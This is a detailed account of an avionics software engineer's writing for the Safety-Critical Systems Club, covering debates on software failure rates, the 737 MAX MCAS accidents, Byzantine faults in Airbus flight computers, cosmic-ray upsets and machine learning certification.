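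Under the model, the 35,040 hours would support a failure rate below about one in 16 months, and the program actually fails once in four years. The 65,535 runs would support a failure probability below about one in 22,000, and the true frequency is one in 65,536. Both of the model's figures are correct as long-run averages. The conclusion that the program has no faults is wrong, but the model never supported it. However, a low average doesn't prevent every aircraft in a fleet from failing on the same morning, along with any backup running the same code. Daniels and Tudor would have had a better objection if they had pressed this point.

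Their remaining examples are weaker:

- **Clustered defects.** Mistakes tend to gather in a few components. Ladkin could not see what this had to do with the model, and he was right. However the mistakes are spread, a fixed program facing a fixed mix of inputs has a fixed chance of failure.
- **Hidden modes.** Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that a particular series of keystrokes would open. Ladkin replied that if such triggers turn up at random in use, they simply count as failures.
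- **Duration.** A million copies running for an hour each do not tell us what one copy will do over a million hours. Ladkin thought the two cases equivalent, which is true if the software resets between trials. A program that slowly runs out of memory could pass every one-hour test and fail on the third day.

Derek Jones, who studies the evidence behind software engineering practice, tried to strengthen the first of these. In *Two Preprints* (Jones, 2022), he argued that one coin is too simple a model because a real system contains many mistakes, each with its own chance of being triggered. But these chances combine into a single constant. If one mistake affects 10 inputs in 10,000 and another affects one other input, the program fails on 11 in 10,000. Jones's point matters more when the software is used differently, because the chance of triggering each mistake may then change by a different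 amount.

### The assumptions behind the hours

Three assumptions carry most of the weight in any claim from failure-free operation.

The software must not change, and Daniels and Tudor say that any change restarts the count unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. They go too far in saying that an observed failure also forces a restart. If the tester leaves the software unchanged, one failure raises the hours needed for 95% confidence from about 3/λ to 4.7/λ. Repairing the fault, however, creates a new program. The requirement is a serious obstacle for a product that receives regular updates, since much of its service record belongs to earlier versions.

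Past use must also be representative of future use. Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter about this than many users of their method would like, requiring the distribution of inputs to be identical, "not merely similar". Their example is a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. A supplier would probably leave that mode out of the operating record. If the combination then occurs occasionally in the customer's system, the software will fail at a rate that could not be predicted from the record.

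Engineers may not even know what the inputs are. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Daniels and Tudor make the same general point about hidden dependencies, and Ladkin agrees that any evaluation has to deal with them.

Finally, somebody must detect every failure, including those hidden by another fault. This depends on what counts as a failure. A test that judged the A320's software against its requirements would have recorded a success even in the Warsaw overrun. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in the same category. They consider flawed requirements the weak point in avionics software, and more hours of testing against the same requirements would not reveal the flaws.

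### Several programs instead of one

Using two programs appears to avoid the need for 342,000 years of testing. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testers could realistically check each program's failure rate separately. EASA favoured dissimilar software, written by separate teams, for flight controls, but said it did not require it.

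Daniels and Tudor respond by citing a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs written independently failed on the same tests substantially more often than chance would predict. Using separate teams also cannot protect against a mistake in the requirements they share. Using the same data, Les Hatton later found that three programs voting on the answer were still five to nine times more reliable than one, a worthwhile gain but far smaller than independent failures would give.

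Daniels and Tudor also traced EASA's position to a draft that the agency had never formally issued. The draft relied on a position paper that certification authorities had since withdrawn. That paper cited three studies, all by Littlewood alone or with colleagues, which did not seem to support EASA's view. Daniels and Tudor therefore used Littlewood's work as evidence for their own side.

### What kind of thing a probability is

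The first replies came on the mailing list on 31 January 2022, three days after publication. Jones wrote in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* (2022) that the article "hits a few nails on the head" and that much of the statistics in reliability papers was no good. He regretted only that the authors had said so little about the lack of data for checking any of the models.

In the same discussion, Ladkin was disappointed. He thought Daniels and Tudor had a "Laplacian" idea of probability as a property of an object, as one half seems to be a property of a fair coin. Modern statisticians more often treat a probability as a long-run proportion or as a degree of belief that evidence can change. Ladkin also complained that the paper never mentioned confidence, and that Daniels already knew the technical answers to several of his own points but had not discussed them.

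The complaint about confidence is partly unfair, because the paper reproduces IEC 61508's table with its 95% and 99% confidence columns. But Daniels and Tudor never explain those columns, and they shift from confidence in a low failure rate to confidence that a program is correct. The complaint about Laplace matters less, because a counter that carries over from one run to the next invalidates the model under any interpretation of probability.

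The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Tudor wrote in *What do we know about software reliability?*, part of a 2020 discussion on the same list, that it is "a nonsense" to accept that software has a reliability. In the same exchange, Ladkin and Jones agreed on a definition of reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a given time in a given environment. Under that definition, a failure rate describes a program together with its use, so the same code can have different rates in different aircraft. Tudor was denying that the code has a rate by itself, which the definition does not claim.

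Jones remained unimpressed by both theories. He told Ladkin that without real-world data, it was "opinions all the way down". Ladkin replied that the leading journals contained sound techniques, but conceded that their prerequisites were often hard to assure in practice.

### Thirty years of safe flying

In place of a failure rate, Daniels and Tudor relied on the service record of DO-178B and DO-178C, now with 27,012 jets in service, and on improvements in automated proof. They reported a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which reviewers looked for 48 errors planted in automotive software. Human review, a commercial checking tool and D-RisQ's tool each found all 48. D-RisQ's tool also found a real error and worked 60 to 80% faster. The trial is evidence that proof can save time, but it provides little evidence on whether proof makes software safer, since the human reviewers also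 found every planted error.

Littlewood and Strigini's most damaging criticism was that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, only an informal one. To make it properly, they wrote, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems had achieved a failure rate of 10^-9, that following the standard was the reason, and how likely the next aircraft was to achieve it too.

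If 30 aircraft types had all met the target and could be treated as independent trials, that would show, at 95% confidence, only that the next type had less than about a one-in-ten chance of missing it. The record is good evidence that the industry's methods work well, but neither the record nor testing can show that a particular new program meets the 10^-9 target.

Ladkin raised another difficulty with abandoning statistics. A colleague's company makes industrial sensors whose software has not failed in decades, but it wrote that software before IEC 61508 existed. Read literally, the standard would require the company to replace proven code with new code before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. Daniels and Tudor have no good answer to this case. But the sensors' record supports the new application only if its inputs resemble the old ones, which is the condition Daniels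 and Tudor meant their examples to stress.

Daniels and Tudor do not seem to have published a reply. The *Archives* of the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal, which run to 2025, list Littlewood and Strigini's letter but no response to it, and no title in the club's publications index up to May 2026 is clearly one.

Both sides cite work that might bring them closer. Littlewood and John Rushby suggested that assessors should estimate the probability that a program is "possibly perfect", meaning free of faults. If the evidence justified a 99% probability of that, the chance of any software failure over the life of a fleet would be at most 1%, however many hours it flew. Proofs, careful verification and failure-free operation could raise the estimate, but assessors would still have to justify it. Daniels and Tudor mention the idea with apparent approval, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend similar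 ways of combining evidence.

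## Accidents, autonomy and AI in his work for the Safety-Critical Systems Club

The SCSC has published most of Daniels' papers. Its members include practising engineers, academics, regulators and tool suppliers, according to EEJournal (2017). Its publications index lists his symposium papers, newsletter articles, a 2022 report on a club visit to Bletchley Park, and a 2025 account of an "impromptu" technical trip, which he wrote with the newsletter's editor, Paul Hampton. Outside the club, he belongs to the Forum on Aeronautical Software and is one of the British experts on the committee for IEC 61508, according to his author biographies. He and Tudor criticised that standard's advice on statistical testing.

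Most of his recent papers for the club are about accidents and near misses. In several of these cases, as in the Warsaw overrun, the software did what its designers had specified.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward to keep them clear of the ground. In wind tunnel tests, the aircraft tended to pitch up when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. This broke a federal rule on how the force needed on the control column must change during a manoeuvre. Boeing found no effective aerodynamic remedy, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail.

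Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new. Daniels analysed the accidents in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) and updated the analysis in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021).

MCAS read one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle was too high for the speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser. Boeing originally limited this movement to 0.6 degrees. It tested that movement in a simulator, saw no significant handling difficulty and classified a failure as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and switch off the electric trim.

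Further simulator tests showed that 0.6 degrees was too little at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. It did not repeat the hazard tests because it considered failures at low speed less serious. Daniels (2020) also pointed out that MCAS had originally needed a high G-force to activate, and that once Boeing removed that condition, a single faulty sensor could set it off.

The "major" classification made the later mistakes easier. It allowed a failure probability of up to one in 100,000 per flight hour, which a single device can usually achieve, so Boeing did not have to use both sensors. It put the software at level C, which did not require a detailed analysis of how each component might fail. It also limited the FAA's involvement. The agency had delegated lower-risk approvals to Boeing, but Hampton and Daniels note that even under the earlier arrangements, FAA staff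 would not have joined the audits of level C software from an established supplier.

On the Ethiopian flight, the two sensors disagreed by more than 59 degrees. MCAS ran for nine seconds and left the stabiliser at 2.1 units, on a scale where level flight is about 5 and full nose down is 0. The pilot had to pull on the column with about 90 pounds of force. During a second activation, the crew switched off the electric trim, as Boeing and the FAA had instructed after the first crash, and tried to turn the manual trim wheel. Each unit takes 15 turns, so returning from 2.3 units to 5 would have taken about 40. At more than 300 knots, the force of the air on the stabiliser made the wheel impossible to turn. The crew appear to have switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and they could not recover.

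In *Correctness by Construction* (2020), a mailing-list discussion, Daniels wrote that there was no evidence that the MCAS software had failed to meet its requirements, but that those requirements specified unsafe behaviour. He thought the engineers had considered only a single activation and overlooked that repeated activations could drive the stabiliser fully nose down. Ladkin (2020) replied that, according to the congressional investigation, Boeing had also changed the activation conditions without revisiting its hazard analysis. Daniels answered that his paper had covered those changes, so the two hardly disagreed.

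If Daniels is right, developing the software to level A from the same requirements would probably not have prevented the crashes. The extra reviews and tests would have checked the code against a specification that allowed repeated activation, and the code would have passed. A more serious classification would have helped mainly by making Boeing examine sensor failures and add redundancy.

Hampton and Daniels summarise the September 2020 report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, which blamed Boeing and the FAA for lapses in design, construction and certification. Boeing had given some FAA officials an "opaque description of MCAS", and colleagues had dismissed concerns raised by some employees. Boeing also had evidence against its assumption about pilots as early as 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation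 and found the result catastrophic.

Daniels' account of the requirements explains how MCAS became dangerous, but the committee's findings better explain why nobody stopped it. The 2021 article draws heavily on those findings and calls the lapses "a very human problem – not one fixable in software". It also disputes a congressman's claim that American-trained pilots would have coped. A US-based crew that tried the Ethiopian scenario in a simulator recovered only by using a technique missing from the MAX flight manual.

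One software error described in the article complicates the view that the code was sound. Boeing had intended the MAX to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. While fixing another problem, a supplier accidentally made the warning depend on an optional display, and Boeing's tests missed the mistake. More than 80% of the fleet lacked the warning, including both aircraft that crashed. The missing warning did not activate MCAS, but it meant the crews had one less clue.

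The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors, shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. EASA also asked for a third source of angle-of-attack data, because when two sensors disagree there is no way to tell which one is wrong. However, it let the aircraft return to service without a third source. Hampton and Daniels answered "Probably, for now" when asked whether the aircraft was safe.

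### Why three computers may not be enough

A third sensor settles a disagreement between two others if every computer receives the same three readings and takes the middle one. It may not if a faulty unit sends different values to different computers. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport and two colleagues compared computers to generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. The problem has roots in aviation. Lamport begins the slides for his talk *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers* with the 1970s oil embargo and the idea of saving fuel with unstable aircraft that only computers can fly.

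Suppose computer A reads a switch on the landing gear and reports to computers B and C whether the aircraft is on the ground. In a safe design, B and C must use the same value if both are healthy, and if A is healthy, every other healthy computer must use the value A sent.

Now suppose A is faulty and sends "ground" to B and "air" to C. B and C exchange what they received, so B has "ground" from A and a report from C that A sent "air". B would have the same messages if A were healthy and C were misreporting A's message. B would have to use "ground" in that case, and because it cannot distinguish the two cases, it must use "ground" in both. By the same reasoning, C must use "air". The two healthy computers now have different values for whether the aircraft has landed. More rounds of messages do not help, because a faulty computer can misreport those too.

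A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. Suppose A sends "ground" to B and C and "air" to D, and each of them passes on what it received.

| Computer | Received from A | Relayed by the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | ground | ground (C), air (D) | ground |
| C | ground | ground (B), air (D) | ground |
| D | air | ground (B), ground (C) | ground |

All three use "ground". If A is healthy and D is faulty, B and C each still have two correct reports and one false one. In general, this method needs at least 3m + 1 computers to tolerate m faulty ones. Fewer are enough if each message carries a signature that no other computer can forge. B and C could then exchange A's signed messages, find that they conflict, and use an agreed default.

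### Two Airbus incidents

On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 carrying 87 people shut down at touchdown in Taipei. The ground spoilers, autobrake and thrust reversers also stopped working. The crew braked manually and stopped the aircraft about ten metres from the end of the runway.

Each of the three computers has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and shuts down if their results differ too much. According to Aviation Safety Network's summary of the Taiwanese investigators' findings, the first computer's two channels were well out of sync. The pilot was moving the rudder pedals just as the computer switched from its control rules for flight to those for the ground, and the difference between the two channels' rudder orders exceeded the limit. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, but their channels were also out of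 sync, and both failed in the same way.

*A real-world Byzantine failure* (Daniels, 2021) identified the incident as a case of Lamport's problem because the two channels had read different values of the same input. His symposium paper, *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022), argued that Lamport's solution would have avoided the incident.

The label stretches the original idea a little, since the findings list timing as the cause and include no broken unit. Two working channels could have sampled a moving pedal at different moments. But the effect was what Lamport described, and agreeing on one pedal value before calculating the rudder order would have removed that source of disagreement. The channels would probably also have had to agree on when to switch to the ground rules.

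Kevin Driscoll, a Honeywell engineer who has published several papers on Byzantine faults, accepted the diagnosis. Driscoll (2021) wrote that an A330 had previously suffered a Byzantine failure among the same components, and that the report describing it did not identify the failure as Byzantine. When they first read about Taipei, he and a colleague predicted that the recommended fixes would make a repeat less likely without removing the cause, and he said the prediction had proved correct.

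He also corrected Daniels, who had said that Boeing designed the 777's flight control system to avoid such failures. The 777's cockpit system has full protection, but the flight control designers discovered the problem too late and had too little network capacity left for the full exchange of messages. They used something closer to signed messages, which gives less provable protection.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2025-0208* (2025) has since required operators of certain A330-941s, a newer version than the Taipei aircraft, to upgrade their flight control computers within 12 months. It cites a triple failure at touchdown with the same root cause, but does not explain how the upgrade prevents it. The upgrade may therefore remove the underlying disagreement or only make a shutdown less likely.

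Daniels' other case involves the thrust reversers of an A320, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop* describes how a crew landing in a strong crosswind selected reverse thrust and then decided to take off again. Each engine has its own control unit, which stows the reverser only if it calculates that the aircraft is on the ground when the pilot moves the thrust lever out of reverse. The left landing gear bounced at that moment. The right engine's unit calculated that the aircraft was on the ground and stowed the reverser, and the engine went to full power. The left engine's unit calculated that the aircraft was in flight, so it left the reverser open and held the engine at idle. The aircraft veered left and crossed the runway edge one foot above the ground, but the crew climbed away and landed safely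 on one engine.

In *Another instance of the Byzantine Generals problem?*, Daniels (2023) concluded that preventing this would have required the two units to agree on the action itself, whether to stow the reversers. Agreement on whether the aircraft was in the air would have helped but not have been enough, because a pilot may move one thrust lever a fraction of a second before the other. The units would then check the shared answer at different times and could act differently, even if they agreed at every instant. He repeated this conclusion in *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320* (Daniels, 2024), where he wondered whether Lamport's paper was so old that engineers were forgetting it.

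Daniels is right that agreement on the aircraft's status would not have been enough, but neither would agreement on the action. If both units had agreed on "flight", the existing rules would have left both reversers open and both engines at idle while the pilots were trying to take off. The rule for stowing the reversers was itself unsafe in a rejected landing. Airbus' study supports this reading, because it found that only A320s and A340s with one family of engines, the CFM56, were vulnerable.

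Airbus plans a software update that changes the stowing rule. It also stresses that crews must not take off again after selecting reverse thrust, but its data from 3.4 million flights showed this happening about once a month. As with MCAS, the software needed a better requirement.

### Cosmic rays and spare copies of data

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suffered an upset while cruising at 35,000 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers received minor injuries. Airbus found that L104, a recent software release for a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, was vulnerable to single event upsets, in which a high-energy particle flips a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a chip. Four weeks later Airbus told airlines to return to the previous release. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how a software update could expose an aircraft to what is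 basically a hardware event.

Airliners have several defences against flipped bits. Their memory chips can usually correct errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is redundancy. Three channels do the same calculation, and if a bit flips in one, the other two outvote it. Simple voting relies on all three channels starting from the same inputs, but a Byzantine fault gives them different ones.

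Software can also protect against particles that corrupt data. In the early 2000s Daniels helped write the software that raises and lowers the landing gear on the Airbus A380. His team kept three copies of every critical value, one with its 0s and 1s swapped. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the others.

Daniels suspected that L104 had added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked this kind of software protection. He presented this as a guess because American investigators had not finished their work and Airbus had released no further details. He had made a similar guess earlier on the mailing list, in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Daniels, 2025). In that discussion, Ladkin relayed a statement by Thales, which makes the computer, that it was not responsible for the function's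 software. If so, Thales may not have been responsible for the missing protection.

The involvement of a particle is also an inference. According to SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre, most experts thought a cosmic ray more likely than a solar storm, because no burst of solar particles was under way at the time. But Australian investigators had judged it extremely unlikely that a flipped bit caused a Qantas A330's violent dive in 2008, so a sudden pitch-down is not by itself evidence of radiation.

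Because the upset came so soon after the release, Daniels inferred that flipped bits are relatively common and that most avionics withstand them. One incident is weak evidence of how common they are. The A380 landing gear software counted every corruption it detected, so better evidence may exist. Daniels wrote that it would be interesting to know the numbers.

### The Post Office, autonomy and AI

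Daniels has also written about software that nobody had classed as safety-critical. The Post Office prosecuted more than 700 British sub-postmasters for theft, false accounting and related offences in connection with faults in its Horizon accounting system. In response, the SCSC extended its remit to any computer-based system that could cause harm. *Looking Beyond the Horizon* (Daniels and Parsons, 2025) examines how problems in such systems get through several layers of defence and hurt people, and what responsibilities the organisation that owns the system has.

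He has published much less on autonomy and AI. In 2022 he co-wrote *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?* with four others. His only other title on the subject in the club's index is *Seminar Report* (Daniels, 2024), which covers speakers' ideas on development methods, testing and assurance at a London seminar on developing safe AI systems. The programme (SCSC, 2024) included talks by Gary Brown of Airbus on certifying machine learning and Richard Hawkins of the University of York on assuring it throughout its life.

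In a later paper, *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* (2025), Brown uses the example of a vision system that warns pilots of obstacles while they taxi. The example shows why a trained model fits DO-178C badly. A developer can require the system to detect a fuel truck, but cannot trace that requirement to particular lines of code, because the behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training. Structural coverage is also nearly useless, because a neural network typically runs the same multiplications and additions for every picture. One test image may therefore exercise almost all the code without showing whether the system would recognise a truck in a different image.

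SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been drafting separate guidance, ARP6983, which they hope regulators will accept as a route to approval. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told the system safety mailing list that the first issue would cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models trained offline rather than in use. He reported that the drafting had reopened the dispute over whether software has a failure rate. EASA's proposed guidance on machine learning accepted failure rates for trained models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position on conventional software.

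Under the definition that Ladkin and Jones had agreed on, a model that has stopped learning has a failure rate for a given mix of inputs, like any other fixed program. If it keeps no memory between pictures, the objection about counters that Daniels and Tudor raised does not apply. But successive pictures from one taxiing aircraft are nearly identical, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. A failure rate measured at dry airports also may not hold in snow.
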